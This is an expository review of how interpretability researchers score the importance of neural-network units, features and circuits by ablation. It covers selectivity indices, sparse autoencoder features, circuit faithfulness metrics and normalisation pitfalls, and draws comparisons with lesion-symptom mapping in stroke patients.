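The average can reverse a ranking too. Suppose that silencing a selective unit lowers accuracy by 50 points on one class and leaves the other 364 unchanged, while silencing an unselective unit lowers accuracy by 2 points on each of 100 classes. The unselective unit ranks first by overall drop (0.55 points against 0.14), but the selective unit ranks first by maximum class drop (50 points against 2). In a layer with many units of both kinds, selectivity would predict less damage by overall drop and more damage by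 maximum class drop, which is what Zhou and colleagues found.

Ablating a unit usually hurt classes related to what the unit responds to. Silencing the waterfall unit also hurt recognition of fountains and hot springs. In the ImageNet network, a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background mattered for recognizing ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. A few classes improved slightly after each ablation, but the researchers saw no meaningful connection between those classes and the unit.

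They also silenced several units together. For each class, they removed the unit whose loss hurt that class most, then the next, and so on. Removing five units from AlexNet's last convolutional layer lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points, averaged over all the Places classes, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. With 200 test images per class, chance is unlikely to account for much of the 40-point drop, so some classes depend on a small part of the layer.

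A unit's selectivity also helps predict which class its ablation will damage most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction on the units of three networks, then tested it on two others. Using only a unit's selectivity for each class, it was right for 38.08% of units, while random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. That is good for such a crude measure, but the low accuracy suggests that the class a unit is most selective for is often not the class its ablation damages most.

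Training methods also affected these results. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, barely changed the network's accuracy but reduced the maximum class drops in every convolutional layer. Dropout, which silences random units during training, greatly reduced them in the layer where the researchers applied it and raised them in the layer before. So if every unit in a layer has a low maximum class drop, that may only mean that training spread the information about each class over many units.

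Averaging over hundreds of classes explains the ImageNet result of Morcos and colleagues well, but their other two networks had only ten classes. If accuracy on one of ten equal classes falls by 50 points, overall accuracy falls by 5 points, which is hard to overlook. The low correlation in their digit network and the negative correlation in their CIFAR-10 network therefore need another explanation, such as redundancy or the position of the layer. The negative correlation came from the early layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues examined mainly the later layers of their networks.

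### Training networks to be less selective

Both groups ablated networks that had already learned to use selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argue that such experiments cannot show whether a network needs selectivity or benefits from it. Ablation may also understate the importance of selectivity if several units share the same property.

They therefore changed how much selectivity the networks learned. A network normally learns by reducing its prediction error on the training images. Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity of the units, $\mu_{SI}$, to the quantity that training minimises:

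$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Training suppresses selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative, because selectivity then adds to the loss, and encourages it when $\alpha$ is positive. They excluded the output layer because its units have to be selective for the network to classify anything.

| Network and data | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
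|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 2.5 | None |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 20 | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of 5 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of 10 | About −1 point |

Encouraging selectivity did harm at every strength they tried. At the strongest setting on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell from about 52% to about 25%.

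A network could satisfy the penalty and stay selective if some weighted combination of units were selective, even though no single unit was. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the combination with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the network had not just moved its selectivity into combinations of units. However, the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, perhaps because they are so close to the output.

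These results are strong evidence that image networks can do without most of their class selectivity. But the bed unit still matters in the network that has it. That network loses 23 points on youth hostels without the unit, even if training could have produced an equally accurate network that never had one. Leavitt and Morcos also scored their networks by accuracy over all classes, which could hide changes in individual classes, as it did in the ablation experiments. They limit their conclusions to convolutional networks that classify images.

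Earlier work on language is also inconclusive. Leavitt and Morcos describe one group that found that silencing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than silencing less selective ones. Another group got mixed results when it silenced a well-known neuron that tracks whether a review is positive or negative.

### Selectivity early in training

If image networks don't need selective units, it is odd that they learn them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason by tracking selectivity as they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part.

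They silenced more and more filters in each part, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the fully trained network, random ablation did more damage than selective ablation in the early and middle parts, but selective ablation did more damage in the last part. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and importance in late layers, but they silenced one filter at a time, and cumulative ablation can reveal damage that single ablations miss. Leavitt and Morcos describe another study in which single ablations showed no benefit from selectivity, but removing many units together showed a mild one.

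In the early and middle parts, silencing selective filters did more damage in the first epochs than later, although random ablation was always more damaging. Ranadive and colleagues then applied the penalty from the earlier work to these parts at a strength of −20. The network learned poorly if the penalty was applied from the start, but almost as well as without it if they waited until after the first epoch. Much weaker penalties made little difference even from the start, which probably explains why Leavitt and Morcos could suppress selectivity throughout training without harm.

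Ranadive and colleagues call the selective units that remain in early and middle layers a vestige of early training. They speculate that a network behaves almost linearly in its first epochs and learns crude shortcuts from image to class that involve every layer. The layers were indeed unusually similar to each other at that stage, but the experiments don't show why suppressing the shortcuts should do lasting harm. The experiments also used only one network design and one dataset.

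### Selective and highly active units

The index ignores how strongly a unit responds, but Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, found that strength matters. They studied AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet. They plotted each unit in a layer by its average activation on all images and its selectivity for a given class, which they defined as the difference (not the ratio) between its average activation on that class and on other classes.

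They then divided the plane into 16 cells with equal numbers of units, so that no cell would do more damage just by being larger. They set all the units in one cell to zero and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 classes, which they call the rank deficit.

In all four networks, silencing the units that were both most selective for the class and most active did the most damage. Silencing selective but quiet units did much less. In AlexNet, silencing the most damaging cell of the third convolutional layer pushed the bookcase class down by nearly 300 places, while the drop for juncos, a kind of bird, never exceeded 60. The layer with the greatest effect also varied by class.

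This may help explain the weak results for selectivity alone, since a ranking by selectivity mixes active units with quiet ones. But some of the effect may come from the method. Setting an active unit to zero changes the layer more than setting a quiet one to zero, and that change can itself disrupt later layers. In AlexNet and VGG16, removing highly active units that were not selective for the class did little harm, so disruption cannot fully explain the effect there. It could explain more in MobileNetV2, where highly active cells mattered consistently whether or not they were selective.

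Hayne and colleagues compared the ablations with linear probes, simple classifiers that they trained to recognise a class from the activations of one cell's units. The probes did best on units that were highly selective for or against the class, where units selective against a class respond to other classes instead. Silencing the units selective against a class had no effect on the network's ability to identify it. Their inactivity helps a probe recognise the class, but the network doesn't need it. Selecting important units by probe accuracy would therefore include a large group whose removal doesn't affect how well the network identifies the class.

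The researchers tested 50 classes in AlexNet but only eight in the other networks. They chose the 4 × 4 grid by hand, and its cells contain different numbers of units in different layers, so deficits are hard to compare across layers.

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, had already compared how units respond with what their loss does. They trained the same small convolutional network on three datasets: handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. For each unit they computed the selectivity index and an equivalent for ablation, with the change in each class's accuracy in place of the unit's activations:

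$$\text{AES} = \frac{\Delta_{max} - \Delta_{av.else}}{\Delta_{max} + \Delta_{av.else}}$$

Here $\Delta_{max}$ is the largest change in the accuracy of any class and $\Delta_{av.else}$ is the average change in the others. They mapped the units, placing those with similar activations close together, and coloured the maps by activation, selectivity and ablation effect. The three colourings highlighted different groups of units. In the clothing network, more than twice as many units were most selective for trousers as for the next class they examined, and almost three times as many had their most selective ablation effect on trousers. Silencing some units raised accuracy on a class.

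They concluded that no single measure describes a unit's role. Their evidence is mostly visual, because they don't report a correlation between the two indices. Their ablation index is also unstable. If one class loses 5 points while the others gain 4 on average, the formula gives $(5+4)/(5-4) = 9$, far outside the range of the original index. They rescaled the values afterwards, but a few such units could still dominate the scale.

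### Recent tests on single neurons

More recent work has mostly compared a chosen group of neurons with a random group of the same size. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) tested a general-purpose audio model on music genres. Silencing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz harmed performance on those genres more than silencing random neurons did. Accuracy on country and pop improved, so an overall score would have understated the damage.

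*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) also found, in a language model, that contrasting inputs was the better way to identify important neurons. The researchers gave every neuron an impact score on each input, then silenced 28 neurons, about 0.006% of the total, chosen in one of three ways. Silencing the neurons whose impact differed most between 10,000 examples of a target task and 10,000 random texts reduced the model's performance by 17.8%. Silencing the neurons with the highest average impact, or random neurons, barely reduced it. A neuron that is influential on every input may thus matter less than one that is influential mainly on the task, which fits the finding that activity predicts damage best when combined with selectivity.

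Neurons can also be selective for a disturbance in the input rather than for a class. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of image noise. Restoring only those neurons to their activations from a paired run did not improve the network's reconstruction of the image.

### The size of the weights

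Engineers who prune networks often assume that large weights are the important ones. Zhou and colleagues found some support for this with whole units. Of the attributes they tested, only the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights increased with the overall drop in accuracy. This sum also predicted the maximum class drop. Morcos and colleagues found that the same sum was unrelated to selectivity in their ImageNet network and negatively related to it in their CIFAR-10 network, so weight size and selectivity evidently measure different things.

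The relationship is much weaker for individual connections. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* uses "neuron" to mean a single weight. It ranks all the weights of a network by size and again by the accuracy lost when each is set to zero. On CIFAR-10, the top tenths of the two rankings shared only slightly more than 25% of their weights. Chance would give about 10%, so ranking by size helps somewhat but misses most of the weights whose removal does the most damage.

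The true overlap may be higher than measured, because silencing one weight in a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, and noise in a ranking lowers its agreement with other rankings. The paper acknowledges this and describes its results for the small network LeNet as more reliable than those for ResNet.

The result was clearer when the researchers removed many weights at once. They deleted the largest tenth of the weights, kept them at zero and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing. The networks recovered from losing any other tenth. When the researchers subdivided the largest tenth, they found that only removing a narrow band around the top 0.1% caused lasting damage, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing the other parts. A very small group of large weights seems to be irreplaceable,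 although the experiment has no estimates of how much the results vary between runs.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Much recent work on language models studies the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few features out of many thousands. Each feature is a direction in the layer's activations, and researchers hope that it corresponds to one concept more cleanly than a neuron does. To find the features behind a behaviour, they usually check which ones are active when it occurs, much as they use the selectivity index to find units that respond to a class. They then silence or amplify those features to change the behaviour.

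Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this step can fail. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Silencing the feature that a standard importance test ranked first barely changed this probability. Silencing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. They chose this example after the main analysis to illustrate the problem.

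Their mathematical argument explains why a score based on recorded activations cannot settle the matter. Write $F(x)$ for the model's output when a layer has the activations $x$, and let $x_1$ be the activations on one recorded prompt. Choose a direction $\zeta$ at right angles to every difference between recorded activations, and define a second output function:

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1)$$

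The extra term is zero on every recorded prompt, so the two functions give identical outputs there, and any correlation or probe computed from the recordings is the same for both. But an ablation can move the activations in a direction that no recorded prompt did. If its average change is $\bar{u}$, the ablation effects under the two functions differ by $\bar{u}^\top \zeta$. Since $\zeta$ can have any length and point either way, the difference can be any number, so the recordings determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

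The proof requires the ablation to move activations outside the range of directions in which the recorded activations vary. The paper's experiments easily met this condition because they compared groups of at most eleven prompts, while a layer of a language model has thousands of dimensions. The small digit classifier from the 2019 ablation study by Meyes and colleagues, the one with unit 12, has only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Their activations on its 10,000 test images probably vary in every direction, so the proof would not apply to it. A selectivity index could still fail to predict ablation damage there, because it doesn't measure how the later layers use a unit.

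Guo and colleagues recommend using the model's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each activation changes. Multiplying the gradient by the change an ablation would make to an activation estimates the ablation's effect, and requires only one backward computation per prompt. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 91–97% of single-feature ablations that had any effect. A linear probe was right in only 17–35% of cases, probably in part because it reads only the last position in the text and predicts no change when a feature is active only earlier. Groups of features chosen by the gradient also had larger average effects on new prompts than groups chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights.

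Features chosen from their activity can still matter a great deal as a group. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected features linked to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Silencing them lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, by 4.3 to 82.1 points. The researchers also silenced equally large sets of other features that were active about as often and as strongly, which rules out the possibility that the chosen features did damage merely by being more active.

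Other tests are less convincing because they measure a decoder's performance instead of the model's. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a linear probe to recognise actions from the features of a video model, then silenced the 50 features with the largest probe weights. Accuracy fell from 19.1% to 16.3%, while silencing 50 random features changed nothing. A probe is bound to lose accuracy without the inputs it weights most heavily, so the drop doesn't show that the video model uses these features. In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), a study of a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity, silencing features tuned to one orientation of a striped pattern mainly harmed the decoding of that orientation. This shows that the features carry information about that orientation, but not that the transformer uses it.

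Selecting features by their ablation effect avoids the mismatch between how active a feature is and how much damage its removal does, but the top-ranked features may not be reproducible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in some models a single direction dominates a layer's activations. The features with the largest ablation effects often reconstruct this direction, and they tend to depend on the random start of the autoencoder's training. Handling the dominant direction separately made the top-ranked features more reproducible. For existing autoencoders, changing how features are selected was enough to find ones that were both important and reproducible.

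## Comparing scores across baselines, group sizes and layers

The third premise behind ranking unit 12 above unit 6 is that their scores are on the same scale. This is almost automatic here, because both units are in the same layer of the digit network, and Meyes and colleagues scored both on the same 10,000 images, starting from the same accuracy of 94.6%. Dividing both drops by the same number could not change their order. Scores are harder to compare between classes or tasks with different starting scores, between groups of different sizes, or between layers. Researchers then usually normalise the scores by dividing them by something or subtracting something from them, and the choice of what to divide by or subtract can change which score is higher.

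### Different starting scores

Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. It recognises 90% of ships and 40% of cats. Silencing unit S lowers its accuracy on ships to 72%, and silencing unit C lowers its accuracy on cats to 26%. Let $A$ be the accuracy before ablation, $A'$ the accuracy after it, and $q$ the chance level.

| Score | Formula | Unit S, on ships | Unit C, on cats |
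|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | $A - A'$ | 18 | 14 |
| Loss relative to the start | $(A - A')/A$ | 20% | 35% |
| Loss relative to the margin above chance | $(A - A')/(A - q)$ | 22.5% | 46.7% |

Unit S ranks first by points lost, and unit C ranks first by both relative scores.

Points lost weight every image equally, so a loss of 18 points means 18 more mistakes per 100 ships. This measure favours classes with high starting accuracy, because the network can lose 80 points on ships before it does no better than guessing, but only 30 on cats. Relative loss is the drop as a share of the images the network used to get right, which is a fifth for ships when unit S is silenced.

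The margin above chance also allows for lucky guesses. If the network truly recognises a share $k$ of a class and guesses on the rest, then

$$A = k + (1-k)\,q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{A-q}{1-q}.$$

On this account, the network recognised 33.3% of cats before the ablation and 17.8% afterwards, a loss of 46.7%. But the assumption about guessing is crude. A network that fails on a cat is more likely to answer "dog" than "ship", and an ablation can push accuracy on a class below chance. If accuracy on cats fell to zero, the network would have lost 133% of its margin over chance.

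Neither relative score is a neutral correction, because both are based on right answers. Comparing mistakes instead would put unit S first again, since mistakes on ships nearly triple, from 10% to 28%, while mistakes on cats rise only from 60% to 74%. Points lost are the natural score for deciding which unit's removal would most harm a working system, provided the two classes are equally common. The share of the margin lost suits measuring how much the network's ability to recognise a class depends on a unit, but it is unstable when the margin is small. If accuracy on a class starts at 12%, the margin is 2 points, and with 100 test images of that class a single changed answer is half of it.

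A class's starting score may affect how much it loses even when the ablated units are chosen at random. Meyes and colleagues silenced a random half of the units in a layer of their networks for digits, Japanese characters and clothing, repeated this 100 times and averaged the drop for each class. Classes with more errors before ablation tended to lose more points, with rank correlations of 0.26 for digits, 0.60 for Japanese characters and 0.48 for clothing. Each correlation was calculated from only ten classes, and none was statistically significant. If the tendency is real, dividing each drop by the class's starting score would widen the difference in drops between easy and hard classes.

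### The share of a logit difference that a circuit recovers

Researchers who study language models often measure logits instead of accuracy. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next word, before it converts the scores into probabilities. In the task where GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives something, the logit difference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A difference of zero means that the model gives both names the same logit, so the logit difference is already a margin above chance.

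The team that found the names circuit for this task scored it by how much of the full model's margin remained after they ablated everything outside the circuit. With $D_{\text{full}}$ for the full model's logit difference on a prompt and $D_{\text{circuit}}$ for that of the circuit alone, the share recovered, in percent, is

$$100 \cdot \frac{D_{\text{circuit}}}{D_{\text{full}}}.$$

The score is the circuit's margin as a percentage of the full model's margin. A circuit that keeps 0.9 of a 1-logit margin therefore scores 90% and ranks above one that keeps 3 logits out of 4, which scores 75%. The score is negative if the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, and it exceeds 100% if the circuit's margin is larger than the full model's. Since the aim is to reproduce the model's behaviour, 130% is as far off as 70%. The score also depends only on the two names' logits,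 so a circuit could reach 100% while giving an unrelated word the highest logit.

Averaging over prompts adds another choice. The team averaged the logit differences first and then computed the percentage. The alternative is to compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. The two methods can rank circuits differently, as in this invented example with two prompts:

| | Margin on prompt 1 | Margin on prompt 2 | Percentage of the averages | Average of the percentages |
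|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Circuit P | 3 | 0.1 | 76% | 87.5% |
| Circuit Q | 2 | 0.15 | 52% | 100% |

Circuit Q gets a perfect score by the average of the percentages, although it halves the margin on one prompt and inflates it on the other. The first method weights prompts by the size of the model's margin. The second weights them equally, so prompts on which the model has almost no preference can strongly affect the score. On the real names circuit, Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second method. They also found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, as expected when dividing by a margin close to zero.

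Miller and colleagues also changed other parts of the test. The circuit's discoverers had described it as a set of connections at particular word positions, but they got their score of 87% by ablating whole components. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. The median was well above 100% when Miller and colleagues also kept to the specified positions, which is the version of the test closest to the original claim. Ablating at every word position lowered the scores. The circuit also scored consistently higher on sentences that mention the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for") than on sentences that mention it second.

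Scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and they advise reporting the worst case as well as the average.

They list six choices that define such an experiment:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
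- which replacement value to use
- which word positions to ablate
- whether to destroy a correct run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Seven well-known earlier studies all differed in at least one of these. We therefore can't conclude that a circuit scoring 95% in one paper is more faithful than a circuit scoring 87% in another unless someone tests both in the same way.

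### Groups of different sizes

Suppose a layer contains 200 units that respond most strongly to dogs and 20 that respond most strongly to trucks. Silencing the dog units lowers accuracy on dogs by 20 points, and silencing the truck units lowers accuracy on trucks by 10. Silencing the dog units does more damage in total, but silencing the truck units does more damage per unit (0.5 points versus 0.1). Group sizes also differ in real networks. In the clothing network of Meyes and colleagues, far more units were most selective for trousers than for the other classes.

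Dividing by group size assumes that effects add up, so that removing 200 units does ten times the damage of removing 20 similar ones. But an accuracy of 90% can't fall by more than 90 points, so the damage per unit has to shrink once a group is large enough. If the units are redundant, the damage per unit grows with group size instead, because removing a few does no harm and accuracy falls only when most of them are removed.

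Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found an extreme case of how much the damage per unit can depend on the group silenced. They ranked the 500 units in the fourth hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 by how informative each was about the image's class. Silencing roughly the top 250 left the network unable to classify anything. But 100 of the 500 units were enough for full performance, so the network could lose the other 400 without getting worse. The damage per unit was zero for the group of 400 and large for the group of 250, so neither figure describes a typical unit.

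The researchers could make a better comparison by silencing equal numbers of units. They could repeatedly silence a random 20 of the 200 dog units and compare the average drop in accuracy on dogs with the 10-point drop from silencing the truck units. This removes the difference in size without assuming that the units' effects add up. It also changes what is measured, because the 180 dog units left active each time may compensate for the 20 silenced. For the fullest comparison, the researchers could plot accuracy against the number of units silenced, from none to the whole group.

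Another control silences random groups of the same size from the same layer and measures their effect on the same class. If $\Delta_G$ is the drop from silencing group $G$, and $R_1, \dots, R_m$ are random groups with as many units as $G$, the excess damage is

$$E_G = \Delta_G - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Delta_{R_j}.$$

The excess holds the number of silenced units fixed, along with the vulnerability of the class. Its results need not agree with the damage per unit:

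| | 200 dog units | 20 truck units |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 20 | 10 |
| Points lost per unit | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Excess, if random groups cost 16 points on dogs and 1 on trucks | 4 | 9 |
| Excess, if random groups cost 5 points on dogs and 9 on trucks | 15 | 1 |

In the last row, almost any ablation damages accuracy on trucks, so the truck units are hardly special, even though they do five times as much damage per unit as the dog units. Classes can differ this much in how fragile they are. When Meyes and colleagues silenced half the filters in the first convolutional layer of their network for Japanese characters, one class lost 30.9 points and another lost 0.4. Scoring a control group on overall accuracy would hide such differences.

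The random groups can also be used to estimate how likely the result is by chance. If $b$ of the $m$ random groups do at least as much damage as $G$, the probability that a group with nothing special about it would do so is about $(b+1)/(m+1)$. If three of 100 random groups match $G$, this is 4/101, or about 4%. Sometimes the difference is too large to need a test, as with the five mathematics heads of Llama-3.1-8B, which did far more damage than five random heads.

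Researchers can match the random groups on more than size, such as on activity, as in the experiment on in-context learning features, but matching can go too far. If units matter because they have large weights, ablating controls with equally large weights may do equal damage, and the excess will be close to zero even for units that are essential to the network.

### Lesion size and coverage in patients

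Neuroscientists can't choose the size of a stroke, so they have to correct for it afterwards. In lesion-symptom mapping, they collect brain scans and test scores from many patients and divide the scans into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, they compare the scores of patients with and without damage there, and they mark the voxel if the difference is statistically significant. Patients with large lesions tend to have worse scores, and their lesions cover more voxels. A voxel can therefore appear to matter because damage there usually comes with a large lesion.

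Correcting for size is difficult partly because strokes don't damage voxels independently. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, explain how this can favour the wrong region. Suppose damage to any part of area A disrupts a function, while area B has nothing to do with it. Thirty patients have the deficit. Each lesion destroys all of B and a third of A, because the same artery supplies both, but which third varies between patients. Each voxel in A is then damaged in about ten patients, and each voxel in B in all thirty, so the method will link the deficit more strongly to B. Adding patients with the same pattern of damage makes the wrong result more statistically significant.

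Mah and colleagues measured the error using scans of 581 stroke patients. They assumed that a function depended on a single voxel, counted every patient with damage there as impaired, ran the standard analysis and calculated how far the centre of the significant region lay from the true voxel. Across 90,469 voxels, the average error was 15.7 mm, enough to place a function in the wrong lobe, and the errors followed the branching of the arteries. When they assumed instead that a function could fail after damage to either of two separate areas, the method placed it mostly in a third area, in the temporal lobe.

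There are several ways to correct for lesion volume:

- The simplest is to include volume as an additional variable in the statistical model, so that the analysis looks for differences that volume does not explain.
- According to *Are visual working memory and episodic memory distinct processes?*, a study of stroke patients, DeMarco and Turkeltaub showed in 2018 that removing the influence of volume from both the test scores and the lesion data corrects the bias most effectively without being overly strict.
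- Direct total lesion volume control, or dTLVC, gives each damaged voxel the value $1/\sqrt{V}$ instead of 1, where $V$ is the patient's lesion volume. A voxel in a lesion of 4 cm³ gets 0.5, and one in a lesion of 100 cm³ gets 0.1. Undamaged voxels stay at zero.

dTLVC resembles dividing by group size, but it uses the square root, so large lesions lose less influence than they would under a per-unit score.

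A correction can also remove part of the real effect. Mah and colleagues point out that lesions reaching the cortex are usually larger than lesions confined to deeper tissue, so a volume correction puts cortical regions at a disadvantage. *The cognitive and neural underpinnings of discourse coherence in post-stroke aphasia* therefore presents its maps both with and without the correction. *Neuroanatomy of post-stroke depression* explains that the correction also changes what a map shows, which becomes whether a symptom is more strongly related to damage in one area than to damage elsewhere, rather than whether damage in that area is related to the symptom at all.

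Moore, Rorden and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses*, compared corrections on the lesions of 959 stroke patients. They ran 384,780 simulated analyses, mostly of the voxel-by-voxel kind. In each one a small sphere of brain tissue was the true location of a function, and the more of the sphere a patient's lesion covered, the worse the patient's simulated score. The results for the voxel-by-voxel analyses were:

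| Volume correction | Analyses with a significant result | Significant results that touched the sphere | Average share of the sphere found | Average share of marked voxels outside the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 68.0% | 42.1% | 96.8% |
| Volume as an additional variable | 68.0% | 70.8% | 43.5% | 95.9% |
| dTLVC | 57.5% | 81.2% | 49.3% | 94.4% |

dTLVC did best on all the accuracy measures, but its analyses found something significant less often. Multiplying the first two columns shows that about 47% of all the analyses with dTLVC produced a result that touched the sphere, against 48% with no correction. Results that missed the sphere entirely fell from about 22% of analyses to 11%. The gain from dTLVC was therefore mostly fewer wrong maps. Even this comparison flatters the corrections somewhat, because the uncorrected row includes all the analyses with a cruder statistical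 test that can't take a volume correction.

Uneven coverage is a separate problem. Strokes often damage the territory of the middle cerebral artery but rarely the front of the frontal lobe, and a rarely damaged region is like a class with ten test images. Moore and colleagues found the sphere far more reliably when more than 50 patients had damage there. A common safeguard is to leave out voxels that too few patients have damaged. In their simulations, 99.8% of significant results touched the sphere without this safeguard, 66.7% when they required damage in more than ten patients, and 22.2% when they required damage in a tenth of the sample. Part of this drop occurs because an analysis can't find a function in tissue it leaves out. Earlier simulations had favoured a minimum of five patients, and Moore and colleagues call their own result surprising.

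*Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* handles unequal regions differently, by giving each one its own damage threshold, whether it is a lobe or a small deep structure. In this study of 148 patients, a region counted as damaged if the lesion there was larger than the median for that region. The researchers then calculated Shapley values to divide the patients' performance among the regions.

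Mah and colleagues prefer a multivariate remedy, in which one model uses all the voxels together. They trained a classifier to predict the deficit from the whole pattern of damage, then examined the weight of each voxel. This separated the two areas correctly in their two-area simulation. Zavaglia and colleagues simulated the same pair of areas and also found that multivariate methods placed the function correctly, while methods that analyze one voxel or area at a time did not. Mah and colleagues warn that multivariate models need hundreds to thousands of patients and may not work for more complicated arrangements.

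Researchers disagree about how necessary multivariate inference is for locating brain functions from lesions. Sperber, in a thesis comparing the methods, argues that earlier studies overestimated the bias of voxel-by-voxel mapping and that correction factors improve the mapping. Nachev (2014), replying to other critics in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, argued that anyone who uses strokes to locate functions needs multivariate inference, because the problem comes from the structure of the lesions rather than the complexity of the brain's functions.

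In simulations by Moore and colleagues, neither the multivariate method they tested nor voxel-by-voxel analysis was clearly better. The multivariate method marked a smaller proportion of wrong voxels than matching voxel-by-voxel analyses (93.6% against 98.5%), but it found less of the sphere (15% against 24%) and more often missed it entirely. Even their best voxel-by-voxel design placed 84% of the marked voxels outside the sphere. They suggest running a sensitive and a strict analysis on the same patients and trusting the regions found by both.

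### Units in different layers

Morcos and colleagues found that more selective filters in their CIFAR-10 network did less damage when silenced, and that part of this came from mixing layers. Amjad and colleagues examined the effect in networks with ordinary, fully connected layers. One of their measures is mutual information,

$$I(T;Y) = H(T) - H(T \mid Y),$$

where $T$ records whether a unit is active on an image, $Y$ is the image's class, $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about $T$, and $H(T \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. A unit that is active equally often for every class has a mutual information of zero.

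In one study, researchers ranked all the units of a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 100 units each and silenced the least informative first. This did more damage than silencing units at random, and far more if the network had been trained with dropout. The difference between the layers explains why. Units in the second hidden layer are generally more informative than those in the first, because they combine simple features into patterns that distinguish classes. Silencing the least informative units therefore removed the first layer, so the second had no features to combine.

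Amjad and colleagues then ranked and silenced units within each layer, and the relationship largely reversed. Silencing informative units generally did more damage than silencing random ones, and silencing uninformative units did less. They call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Four invented units are enough to produce it:

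| Unit | Layer | Mutual information | Points lost when silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 0.2 | 14 |
| c | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| d | 2 | 0.6 | 3 |

Within each layer, the more informative unit does more damage. Across all four units, the rank correlation between information and damage is −0.6.

They averaged their results over 50 networks for the digits and for clothing, and over 35 for CIFAR-10, so the reversal doesn't depend on one random starting point. The reversal was less clear in networks with batch normalisation and in those whose units use a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU. They conclude that comparing their measures across layers is "ill-advised", and that anyone who prunes units by such a measure should do it one layer at a time.

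Ablation scores are less exposed to this problem because accuracy is measured on the same scale whichever layer the silenced unit belongs to. Researchers can therefore compare scores directly to find the unit whose loss would reduce this network's accuracy most. The comparison is less useful for judging whether a unit is unusually important for its layer, because silencing units in the earlier layers of these networks generally did more damage than silencing units in the later ones. Control groups should therefore come from the same layer as the units being tested. Selective units from a late layer might look unimportant if researchers compared them with random groups drawn from the whole network, because those groups would include early units.

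The size of a unit also changes between layers. The networks of Meyes and colleagues have 64 filters in each convolutional layer and 512 units in each fully connected hidden layer. For each image, a filter in the first convolutional layer outputs 196 numbers and a fully connected unit outputs one. Silencing half of each layer therefore removed 6,272 numbers from the first convolutional layer and 256 from a fully connected one. In the digit network, the classes 2 and 7 depended most on the third convolutional layer, while 1, 8 and 9 depended more evenly on all three. Classes can safely be compared within a layer because they all underwent the same ablation, but comparing layers assumes that removing half of one is as large a change as removing half of another.

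Small scores are hard to interpret even when the comparison between layers is fair. In the clothing network of Amjad and colleagues, silencing the 50 lowest-ranked of the second layer's 100 units did almost no damage. The layer's units had high values on all the measures, so the silenced ones were not simply inactive or irrelevant. Amjad and colleagues believe that many of them were redundant, so the remaining units still carried the information the network needed.

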